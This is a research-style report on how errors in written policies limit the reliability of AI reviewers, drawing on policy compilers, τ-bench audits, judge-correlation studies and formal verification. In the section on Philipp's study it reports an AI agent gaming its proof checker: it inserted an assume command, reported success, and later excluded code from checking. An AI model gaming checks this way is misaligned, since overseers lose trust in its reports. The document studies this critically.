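*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a system first called PCAS and later renamed FORGE. The system records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, then applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language. It permits an action only if a rule allows it and no rule denies it. If the policy omits a condition, the system can't enforce it.

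| System | What it takes as given |
|---|---|
| NOMOS | The compiled rules, the conditions on the prepared list and the structured records |
| LEANGUARD | The hand-corrected formal rules, the records and the customer's consent |
| PCAS | The Datalog rules and a complete, accurate log of events |
| ToolGuardian | The policy, the evidence about each tool and the limits set for each task |

Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks after a language model translates a policy into Datalog. The coverage check tests whether each relevant requirement in the prose has a formal rule, and the faithfulness check tests whether a passage in the prose justifies each formal rule. One way to carry out these checks is back-translation, in which someone turns the formal rules back into prose and compares the result with the original.

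A back-translation would expose the mistake in AWS's gold-or-platinum example, because it would describe refunds for customers who hold both tiers. Palumbo and colleagues note that when a check like this fails, the translation may be wrong or the original may be ambiguous.

Back-translation works less well when the correct meaning depends on several clauses. The airline's basic economy rule would translate back to "basic economy flights cannot be modified", which matches its source sentence. A reader would notice the mistake only by reading that sentence together with the clause about cabins. If the same language model translates in both directions, it may also turn a faulty rule back into the original sentence, which would make the error harder to see.

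A perfect back-translation still only tests the formal rules against the written policy. Rule 4 at the refund desk, "Permit any account change requested by staff", might become this Datalog rule, where ":-" means "if":

Allow(a) :- AccountChange(a), RequestedByStaff(a).

Translated back into prose, it permits any account change that staff request. This sentence matches rule 4, so it passes both the coverage and faithfulness checks. The bank-account error remains because neither check involves asking the author what "any account change" was meant to include.

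Tests on complete tasks can provide some evidence about whether the rules produce the right outcomes. Palumbo and colleagues ran three leading models on τ²-bench with and without their formal rules, giving the models the prose policy both times. With the rules, average success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model's score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Average success on retail tasks rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. Rules that often blocked proper actions would probably have lowered these scores. To run a similar test, a company would need someone who knows the intended policy to supply cases with known correct outcomes.

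### When checking errors matter more

Correcting a policy helps little if the reviewer can't apply it. Suppose the refund desk's policy is wrong for 5 requests in 100, and its reviewer misapplies the policy to 60 in 100, roughly the rate of disagreement in PROBE. Most of the wrong decisions would remain even if the shop corrected every policy error, so improving the reviewer would be more urgent than improving the policy.

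Whether more mistakes come from the policy or the reviewer depends on the rule. A program with the right date can compare an order's age with a 90-day limit almost without error, so most of the remaining mistakes come from the policy, its translation or the records. For a rule about whether an agent should have suggested a return flight, a judge's own mistakes may outnumber those caused by the policy. Many companies' policies contain both kinds of rule, so the main source of mistakes can differ from one sentence to the next.

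Some apparent checking errors also come from the policy. In the NOMOS audit, 43 of the 77 disagreements came from different readings of the confirmation clause, and 30 came from the judge's factual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes about dates and baggage charges, but the airline would still have to decide how many times a customer must confirm.

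## Why a reviewer that trusts its policy cannot be more reliable than the policy

Even if the refund desk's reviewer never misread a rule or a record, it would still approve the refund to the gold customer under fraud review, because rule 1 permits it. A literal reviewer's reliability therefore has an upper limit, which under simple assumptions is one minus the policy error rate. If a shop's policy is wrong for 5% of requests, the shop can't get more than 95% of its decisions right by improving the reviewer.

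### The premises and the formula

The argument has four premises.

1. The reviewer gives one of two answers, permit or deny.
2. The intended policy gives exactly one right answer for each action.
3. The written policy gives the wrong answer for a share e of the actions under review.
4. The reviewer departs from the written policy only by mistake, and its mistakes are equally likely whether the policy is right or wrong.

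With only two answers, a reviewer can reach the right decision by following a correct policy or by misapplying a wrong one. Let r₀ be the chance of a checking error where the policy is right, and r₁ the chance where it is wrong. The share of verdicts that agree with the intended policy is

A = (1 − e)(1 − r₀) + e·r₁

The second term is luck. It covers cases like the careless reviewer that skips rule 1 and so refuses the customer under fraud review.

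Under the fourth premise, r₀ and r₁ are the same number, r, and the formula becomes

A = (1 − e)(1 − r) + e·r = 1 − e − r(1 − 2e)

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so any increase in r lowers A. A is therefore highest when r = 0, where it equals 1 − e.

Here are the results for 10,000 actions when the policy error rate is 5%.

| | Checking error rate 2% | Checking error rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
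| Policy right, reviewer follows it | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Policy right, reviewer misapplies it | 190 | 0 |
| Policy wrong, reviewer follows it | 490 | 500 |
| Policy wrong, reviewer misapplies it | 10 | 0 |
| Right decisions | 9,320 (93.2%) | 9,500 (95%) |

Perfect checking removes 190 wrong decisions but also 10 lucky ones, for a net gain of 180.

Swapping the values of the two error rates in the simplified formula leaves A unchanged. If the shop kept its imperfect reviewer but halved the policy error rate to 2.5%, it would get 95.6% of decisions right, slightly more than a perfect reviewer would with the old policy.

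Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they test a program against human-assigned labels, some of which are wrong. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) assumed that the labeller made mistakes at a known rate and independently of the program. They also derived upper and lower bounds for the program's true error rate when the labeller's mistakes and the program's are not independent.

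Independence matters just as much for a reviewer. Suppose the shop knows only that its policy is wrong for 500 of 10,000 actions and that its reviewer makes 200 checking errors. If all 200 errors occur where the policy is right, the reviewer gets 93% of decisions right. If they all occur where the policy is wrong, it gets 97% right, which exceeds the 95% limit set by the policy.

### Beating the limit

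A reviewer beats the limit if A is greater than 1 − e. The condition simplifies in two steps:

(1 − e)(1 − r₀) + e·r₁ > 1 − e

e·r₁ > (1 − e)·r₀

r₁ / r₀ > (1 − e) / e

When e is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. To be more reliable than the policy, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to depart from it where the policy is wrong as where it is right, because the policy is right on 19 times as many actions. This means more than half of the reviewer's departures must be corrections.

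A more accurate policy is harder to improve on in this way. Since r₁ can't exceed 1, a reviewer could beat the limit only if r₀ is low enough.

| Policy error rate | r₁ / r₀ must exceed | r₀ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% |

If a policy is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer that corrected all of those errors but wrongly departed from 6% of the policy's correct decisions would still be less reliable than the policy.

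A reviewer that applies its policy literally might make mistakes somewhat more often on faulty rules. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for customers who are "gold and platinum", which makes so little sense that a language model might misread "and" as "or" and reach the decision the author wanted. But a 19-fold difference is unlikely to arise by accident. To depart from the policy so selectively, a reviewer would need some evidence of the organisation's intentions besides the rule it was applying.

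The limit is harder to exceed when the reviewer has more than two possible answers, because misreading a wrong policy can lead to another wrong answer. Suppose the reviewer also sets the amount of each refund. The policy gives $40, but the shop would want $25. If the reviewer misreads the policy and pays $30, the refund is still wrong.

### What an average hides

Suppose the shop would want to deny 100 of 10,000 proposed actions. Its policy permits 20 of those 100 and denies 50 others that the shop would want to permit.

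| | Shop would permit | Shop would deny |
|---|---|---|
| Policy permits | 9,850 | 20 |
| Policy denies | 50 | 80 |

A perfect literal reviewer gets 9,930 decisions right, or 99.3%. But it lets through a fifth of the harmful actions, and 50 of the 130 actions it denies are proper. The overall figure looks good mainly because harmful actions are so rare that a program that approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

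Testing the reviewer may not reveal the problem. If staff produce the answer key by looking up what the policy requires for each action, the key contains the same 70 errors and the reviewer scores 100%. A reviewer that stopped 15 of the 20 harmful actions would score lower, at 99.85%, because those 15 decisions would not match the key.

The formula also gives every wrong decision the same weight. Suppose each harmful action costs the shop $400 and each wrongful refusal costs $5 of staff time. The literal reviewer's errors cost 20 × $400 + 50 × $5 = $8,250. Another reviewer stops 15 of the 20 harmful actions that the literal reviewer allows, but refuses 40 more proper ones. It is right only 99.05% of the time, yet its errors cost 5 × $400 + 90 × $5 = $2,450. A shop with those costs would prefer the second reviewer, although its accuracy is below the limit.

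An experiment on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, shows that rare but serious mistakes can escape a reviewer that seems dependable. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 conversations in which agents handled airline and retail requests, then had an AI judge pass or fail each one. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

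Two people labelled 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a booking against the policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, even when Im gave it the policy or the full transcript. A judge based on a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

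The policy forbade these actions, so the judge's mistakes were errors in checking compliance. A faulty policy would have a similar effect if it were wrong about the few actions that matter most.

### Votes among several reviewers

An organisation might hope to reduce mistakes by having several AI reviewers vote. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and that jurors make their mistakes independently.

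However, jurors in a real trial all see the same evidence. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives the example of a hair that the wind blows from an innocent person to the scene of a crime. The hair could mislead every juror, and adding jurors wouldn't help.

Dietrich and List assume that each juror will probably reach the best interpretation of the evidence, and that jurors misinterpret it independently of one another. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the best interpretation, so the chance that it is right about the crime approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

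For AI reviewers, the written policy corresponds to the evidence and the intended policy to the truth about the crime. Suppose the policy error rate is 5% and each reviewer independently misapplies the policy to 10% of actions. If the reviewers decided each of 10,000 actions by majority vote, the results would be as follows.

| Reviewers | Correct policy, wrong verdict | Wrong policy, lucky correction | Right decisions |
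|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 86.0% |
| 3 | 266 | 14 | 92.5% |
| 9 | about 8 | fewer than 1 | 94.9% |
| Limit as the number grows | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

Voting helps a great deal until checking errors become rare. But it also removes the errors that happen to correct the policy, so the panel becomes less accurate on the 500 actions where the policy is wrong. At least eight of the nine reviewers would probably approve the refund to the gold customer under fraud review, and their agreement might reassure the shop.

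When a policy has two defensible readings, voting may not choose the one the organisation wants. The theorem applies only if each reviewer is more likely than not to choose the best reading. If most models interpreted one "yes" as covering both the kettle and the lamp refunds, a bigger panel would only choose that reading more reliably.

AI models also share mistakes that don't come from the policy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

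n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 would make nine judges worth nine votes, and a correlation of 1 would make them worth one. The measured average was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

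The panel answered 72.0% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the best single model answered 71.8% correctly. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have scored about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On a second set of questions, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member scored 84.2%.

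Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Newer models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of those that remain.

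Some errors that AI judges share may come from the text they apply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge that graded work against written criteria, and found that they tended to be wrong in the same places. Possible causes include that every judge read the criteria literally and that the human graders knew conventions the criteria left out. The data couldn't separate these from other causes, such as similar training.

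### Which actions come up for review

The formula requires the share of actions on which the policy is wrong, and few studies measure it. Firewall and cloud studies mostly count faulty rules or excess permissions. To get from faulty rules to e, an organisation would need to know how often each rule decides a case:

e = Σ qⱼwⱼ

Here qⱼ is the share of actions that rule j decides, and wⱼ is the share of those decisions that are wrong. The refund desk might have the following figures.

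| What decides the case | Share of actions | Share decided wrongly | Contribution to e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: refunds to gold customers | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Rule 2: no refunds after 90 days | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3: no refunds under fraud review | 0 | none decided | 0 |
| Rule 4: account changes for staff | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Default: no rule matches | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.1% |

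Three of the four rules are faulty, since rules 1 and 4 are too broad and rule 3 never takes effect. But the policy is wrong for only 2.1% of actions. More than two thirds of those errors come from the default, which refuses ordinary customers some refunds that the shop would want to pay. These refusals happen because a rule is missing, so counting faulty rules would leave out the largest source of error.

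These shares also depend on which agent is making the requests. Suppose the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example are different ways of getting money from the shop improperly, and the policy permits 20 of them. An agent that tries one at random has a 20% chance of approval. If it tries ten different ones at random, the chance that the reviewer approves at least one rises to about 90%.

Even without intending harm, the agent may keep looking for a way to finish its task after each denial, stopping only when an action is approved. Policy errors would then be much more common among the approved actions than in ordinary traffic. If the policy's error rate e exceeded one half for some group of requests, a reviewer would do better on that group by giving the opposite of the policy's answer, but it could not know this from the policy alone.

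In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) observed an AI agent finding such routes. Philipp had agents write security software and prove mathematically that it met certain requirements, and a program called GNATprove checked the proofs. When one agent couldn't prove some of the requirements, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove assume a statement is true, and then reported success.

A person noticed, and Philipp added an instruction forbidding this use of the command. The agent later avoided proofs another way, by using a setting that excludes code from checking. Like rule 4 at the refund desk, this setting was a broad permission with a proper use. Some parts of the software need it, so Philipp couldn't ban it altogether.

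Mathematicians use this kind of search to find errors in formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project involving Google DeepMind, collects mathematical problems in Lean, the language used for LEANGUARD's proofs. AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find incorrectly formalised statements. A statement with a missing condition may be much easier to prove or disprove than the intended problem, so a system that attempts thousands of statements tends to succeed on the faulty ones.

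*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one such slip, in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version required m to be nonzero when it should have required n to be nonzero.

### Unsettled intentions

The second premise was that the intended policy gives one right answer for each action. In practice, two managers at the shop might disagree about gold customers with old orders, or might never have thought about them.

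Suppose the managers agree that the policy is right for 9,300 of 10,000 actions and wrong for 500, but disagree about the other 200. A reviewer that applies the policy literally and without error is then between 93% and 95% reliable, depending on whose view the shop adopts. Improving the reviewer can't narrow that range. Someone with authority has to decide the disputed cases, just as only the airline in the NOMOS tests could decide how many actions one "yes" authorised.

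### Safeguards that don't rely on the policy

The limit applies only to the reviewer's decisions, and an organisation may have other safeguards. The shop's bank could hold a suspicious payment, or its payment system could cap refunds at $300. If a second safeguard stopped half of the 20 harmful actions that the policy permits, only 10 would get through.

The safeguard works only if it uses information that doesn't come from the faulty policy. For example, a bank may know that other people have reported an account for fraud. But a second reviewer with the same four rules would approve the same refunds as the first.

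Safeguards can also hold proper actions by mistake. If the bank held 1% of the 9,850 proper actions that the policy permits, it would delay about 99 of them to stop ten harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from the delays compares with the harm prevented.

In some runs of Im's study, the agent's proposed changes had to pass "gates" that checked the evidence, sent rejected changes back to the agent for correction or handed the case to a person. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding gates did not significantly reduce this rate.

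Im traced some of the gates' decisions and found a possible reason they rejected valid requests. The gates worked from a summary of the evidence that left out details the agent had, such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity.

A much simpler check caught all 11 of the forbidden changes that the two people had confirmed. It compared whether the agent had changed the database with whether the benchmark expected a change. It needed no language model, but it did need part of the benchmark's answer key, which a shop doesn't have for new requests. The result shows how much a little reliable information about the intended outcome can help even a crude check.

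### Bugs in formally verified software

Software engineers have tried to bring checking errors close to zero through formal verification. They write a specification of what a program should do, then use another program to check a mathematical proof that the code meets it. If the formula is a good guide, the remaining errors should lie in the specification or in the proof's other assumptions.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages are lost or a machine crashes. The researchers read the code, ran tests and spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the procedures that keep the computers consistent. They found 16 bugs, none of them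 in the protocols.

| Location | Bugs | Closest counterpart for an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to networks, disks and users | 11 | False records, or an action that differs from the one the reviewer approved |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the program that checks or enforces the rules |
| Specifications | 2 | Policy errors |
| Verified protocols | 0 | Checking errors |

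The result only partly supports the argument. Perfect checking did leave errors elsewhere, but most of them came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. For example, Verdi's server was written as if each user's request would arrive in one piece, so it crashed when a request arrived in several. Another bug let a user hide extra commands inside an ordinary request.

A reviewer can fail in a similar way if a database wrongly lists a customer as gold. The formula leaves out such mistakes unless they count as checking errors, so a literal reviewer with correct facts can achieve a reliability of at most 1 − e, and false facts can lower that limit.

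One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, which matters because networks sometimes deliver a message twice. The programmers had included protection against duplicates anyway. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch it off, and the altered program still passed verification. The equivalent at the refund desk would be a policy that allowed duplicate refunds and an agent that happened never to request one.

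IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification lacked this requirement but didn't consider the omission a bug. They understood the property they were proving differently, and they pointed out that other software could remove the duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect the protection. Even in formal verification, the number of specification errors can depend on whose intentions the specification is judged against.

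The other specification bug was a test that could never fail. In an example photo-sharing program, Chapar's developers wanted to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. By mistake, the test checked again that the post was there, which the program had already established, so it passed without checking the photo. A policy can contain a similar mistake, such as a safeguard for refunds over $500 that applies only to orders under $100.

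Neither specification bug caused a running server to give a wrong result. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component fails only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verification tools contain a matching one. Similarly, an action that a policy wrongly permits does no harm unless an agent proposes it. But a wrongful denial doesn't require a second mistake, because if a policy forbids something the shop would want, an honest agent's proper request is enough to produce the error.

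The study also shows why good checking is worthwhile. Fonseca and colleagues examined 555 bug reports from four widely used distributed systems that had no formal proofs, and found that 12 concerned the protocols. They caution against comparing these systems directly with the verified ones, which were smaller research prototypes with far fewer users. The table covers only three systems and 16 bugs, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere.

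### Faulty specifications behind correct proofs

More recent examples come from Philipp's project, where AI agents produced a collection of security software. GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but most of those for the communication software established only that the programs wouldn't crash or misuse memory, not that they did what they were supposed to do.

One component, for an encryption method called FrodoKEM, packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. The component passed every proof, and it passed tests with known answers for the smallest version. The mistake showed up only in the same kind of test for the larger versions.

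In another component, an agent put two items in the wrong order when creating the keys for a secure connection. No proof covered the order because nobody had specified it. The opening exchange with another program, OpenSSH, seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed.

Both tests succeeded because they brought in information from outside the specification. The known answers came from the method's official documentation, and other people had written OpenSSH from the published standard. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, so that the program passes despite the error. Likewise, the reviewer would pass a test if the refund desk's staff based the answer key on the faulty rules.

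*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checking programs, similarly concludes that once computers have checked the code and the proofs, "specifications are the remaining risk". Independent reviewers found errors in the specifications that the agents' own tests had missed. Some checking errors also remain, since the project found bugs in a verification tool that let it accept false statements. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, likewise notes that AI agents and other automated tools exposed several faults in Lean.

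Mathematics offers a better estimate of how often experts write faulty specifications. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand. Team members then reviewed every statement, and AI models audited the results.

| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
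|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the team's formal statement | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

Experts wrote and reviewed the formal statements, but 22% still contained a mistake. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of a statement with such a mistake, even though the statement differed from the theorem in the paper. The team corrected all the mistakes before releasing the statements.

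The seven problems in the published papers resemble policy errors because the mistakes were already in the source. Most were trivial. For example, one theorem allowed a quantity to be zero, although the result is false then. Experts would probably have understood what the author meant, but a program that takes the text literally needs the exception in writing. When the intended meaning was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors.

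*Formal Conjectures* similarly sorts 291 faulty statements that its contributors had corrected by whether the fault arose in the translation, from a detail the source left unstated, or from an error in the source. At least 83% arose in the translation. This suggests that a company that translates a prose policy into formal rules could add many errors to those already in the prose.

The 22% isn't an estimate of a policy error rate, because a single overlooked case, even a rare one, makes a mathematical statement wrong. But a refund rule that is wrong only for orders of exactly $500 still gives the right answer for nearly every customer.

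## Tests of AI agents given flawed policies

Researchers have also tested AI agents on customer-service policies written in ordinary prose that turned out to contain mistakes. The main studies use τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, on which Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS.

### How τ-bench scores an agent

τ-bench appeared in June 2024, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, in which the AI company that created the benchmark announced its latest version. Each task has four parts:

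- a simulated customer, which is a language model with private instructions about what to ask for;
- a policy document in prose, which the agent receives;
- tools that let the agent look up and change records in a database;
- a reference outcome, usually a list of the correct actions, which the agent doesn't see.

After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one the reference actions would have produced. If the agent made an extra change or left one out, it fails the task. The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks and the retail part has 114.

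This scoring works only if the policy leads to the reference outcome. In one airline task, a customer named Noah Muller complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a $50 certificate to someone who complains about a delay and "wants to change or cancel the reservation", but only after "changing or cancelling the reservation". Muller doesn't ask for either, yet the reference outcome includes the certificate. An agent that follows the policy as written doesn't offer him the certificate and fails the task.

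Researchers have variously argued that the mistake is in the policy, that it is in the answer key, and that the clause has two defensible readings.

### An audit of the airline and retail policies

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched both policies for "loopholes", places where a competent agent could defend more than one action from the text. If no reading of the policy supports the reference answer, Cao calls the problem an "annotation conflict", because the mistake is in the answer key.

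Cao audited the policies in two stages. Before looking at any agent's results, Cao checked, with help from an AI tool, whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, fitted with other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. Three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3) then attempted all 164 tasks four times each, for a total of 1,968 runs. Where agents failed, Cao checked whether they had relied on an unclear clause and whether a competent person could have made the same decision.

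Cao sorts the loopholes into five kinds. The numbers in the last column come from counting the entries in the paper's catalogue.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't address the situation | May a customer who can't change a flight cancel it and book another? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but leaves out a boundary case | Does a customer who keeps a delayed flight get compensation? | 6 |
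| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance | Does the "health or weather" condition limit cancellations or only refunds? | 0 |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something the policy never defines | When do "the last 24 hrs" begin, and do they include exactly 24 hours? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may use one after another | May a customer upgrade a ticket that can't be changed and then change it? | 3 |

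Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The catalogue has 18 entries, 16 for the airline and two for retail. Cao excludes the only example of conflicting clauses as an annotation conflict, which leaves 17 loopholes of four kinds, although the paper presents five kinds. The paper reports that agents' failures confirmed five of the 17, but two of these concern the same compensation clause and the same two tasks. The paper also refers once to seven airline loopholes that current tasks exercise, but seven is the number of tasks affected.

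### The seven affected airline tasks

The table gives the number of successes in four attempts.

| Task | Customer's situation | Reference answer | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Complains about a delay | Give a $50 certificate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 27 | Complains about a delay, three passengers | Give a $150 certificate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Complains about a delay, flying business class | Offer nothing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
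| 13 | Wants a new destination on a basic economy ticket | Refuse and transfer to a person | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 29 | Wants to fly to JFK instead of LaGuardia | Change the flights | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | Wants a nonstop flight on a basic economy ticket | Upgrade the cabin, then change the flight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | Wants a refund or a later flight after a family emergency, on a basic economy ticket | Refuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |

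Agents succeeded in 37% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and in 51% of attempts at the other 43. GPT-5's success rate was 32 percentage points lower on the affected tasks (32.1% against 64.5%), while the other two models' rates were about five points lower. GPT-5 was the best model on the unaffected tasks, and Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have lost the least.

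GPT-5's drop depends heavily on which reading of the compensation clause the answer key is based on. In all four attempts at task 2, GPT-5 concluded that it could pay only if the customer changed or cancelled, and in three attempts at task 27 it withheld the certificate. If the answer key were based on this stricter reading, those seven failures could have counted as successes. That would raise GPT-5's total to up to 16 of 28 attempts (57%), about seven points below its success rate elsewhere.

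In its remaining attempt at task 27, GPT-5 changed the customer's flights to satisfy the condition, then issued a certificate for $150. It carried out every reference action but failed because the flight change left the database in the wrong state.

The models also disagreed about upgrades. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets every passenger change cabin "without changing the flights". GPT-5 and Mistral concluded that a customer could upgrade to economy and then change flights as an economy passenger. In task 32, Kimi decided that the original restriction still applied after an upgrade. The reference answer for task 32 uses the upgrade, but the one for task 45 rules it out, so an agent that always followed one reading would get one of them wrong.

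At least 12 of the 53 failures on the affected tasks had causes other than an unclear policy. All four of Kimi's attempts at task 2 ended in tool errors or missing data before it reached the question of compensation, and three of its attempts at task 27 also ended in tool errors. Mistral's two failures on task 5 came after it accepted a customer's false claim to be a gold member. In its three failures on task 45, it correctly stated a restriction and then broke it. In the report's terms, these 12 failures are closer to checking errors than to policy errors.

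Cao also measured how often a model succeeded in some attempts at a task and failed in others. For each model and task, the variance of the four results is

v = p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. It is 0 if all four results agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The average was 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others. The same model, given the same clause, was therefore more likely to reach different outcomes on the affected tasks. With only seven such tasks, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

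### Why the retail tasks were unaffected

The retail policy has two loopholes, but neither affected any task. One is in a rule that an agent may use the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only "once per order". It is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. The other concerns what an agent may do with an order after modifying it.

In both cases, the software lets agents act on only one reading of the rules. When an agent modifies an order, the tool changes the order's status, and the other tools then reject further changes.

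The airline tools leave more of the checking to the agent. Cao counted 18 input checks in them, compared with 32 in the retail tools. The airline policy states that the software doesn't check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. After most changes, an airline booking can still be changed again, so an agent can upgrade a ticket and then switch the flight.

Cao proposes that loopholes affect results when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce fully. The results for the two policies fit this explanation, but the airline's policy is both more complex and less well enforced, so comparing them can't separate the effect of complexity from that of weak enforcement. The retail result also doesn't show that the tools enforce what the shop would want. If the shop meant to let agents retry after a failed call, a tool that counted the failed call would consistently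 enforce the wrong policy.

### Repairing the tasks instead of the policy

Sierra has since released τ³-bench, with corrections based partly on an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and other users. Cao compared the old and new files and found substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with loopholes, but no changes to the wording of either policy.

The changes mostly alter the customer's behavior so that the unclear clause doesn't come up. In task 45, the customer now refuses any upgrade, so the agent never has to decide whether an upgrade would allow a flight change. In task 32, the customer now asks for the upgrade. In task 2, the customer refuses to change or cancel, and the reference answer no longer includes a certificate.

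Cao calculates that 29 tasks chosen at random would have had a 1.6% chance of including all seven. This is weaker support for the audit than it sounds, because both teams were looking for tasks with questionable answers and would tend to find the same ones.

Cao also objects that the new tasks contradict each other, since task 32 permits the upgrade and task 45 refuses it. But the two answers can be consistent, because one customer wants the upgrade and the other rejects it. Cao's own proposed repair is a single sentence that would forbid agents to suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer asks for it, and this rule produces both results. The stronger objection is that anyone who writes a new task about a customer willing to upgrade will have to guess what the policy means, and so will the agent.

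### Treating the answer key as the intended policy

Choi and colleagues, whose formal definition of a policy gap distinguishes written from required policy, instead treated the policy as flawed wherever it contradicted one of the benchmark's reference answers. They took the answer as what the organisation required and tested whether agents could learn that requirement.

They started with tasks that four models had consistently failed, and looked for failures that came from the policy instead of the models' abilities. This gave them seven airline tasks and three retail tasks, which involved four faults:

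- The airline policy pays compensation for a delay only to customers who want to change or cancel.
- It forbids a change of destination, with no exception for airports that serve the same city.
- It limits insured cancellations to health and weather reasons.
- The retail policy allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, with no exception for defective goods.

For each of the ten tasks, Choi and colleagues wrote three variants that kept the fault. In one retail task, a customer whose office chair arrived broken first asks to return it, then asks for an identical replacement. In the simplest variant, the customer asks for the replacement immediately. In another variant, a different customer has a cracked cycling helmet, and the most complicated variant adds the return of a thermostat to the helmet request.

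Agents that received only the written policy did far worse on the variants than on the original tasks.

| Model and policy | Original tasks | Variants, written policy only | Variants, with PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

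Scores in the second column fall so far partly because Choi and colleagues chose tasks that these models already failed, then wrote variants in which an agent that follows the policy literally is bound to fail. Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 0.66 to 0.01 shows that it almost never departed from the airline policy in the way the answer key required. Because the tasks were selected this way, the drop doesn't measure how often policy errors arise in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the required outcome in about 30% of its airline attempts without any correction.

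### Learning from corrections

PolicyBank, the system in the last column, keeps notes on how to apply the policy to each type of action. After each task, a second model reads the conversation and the developer's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or leaves the notes unchanged. The agent can look up the notes during later tasks. In the test, the three variants came immediately after the task they were based on.

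Choi and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback using Gemini 3 Pro and the airline variants.

| Information about the fault | Average success | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 |
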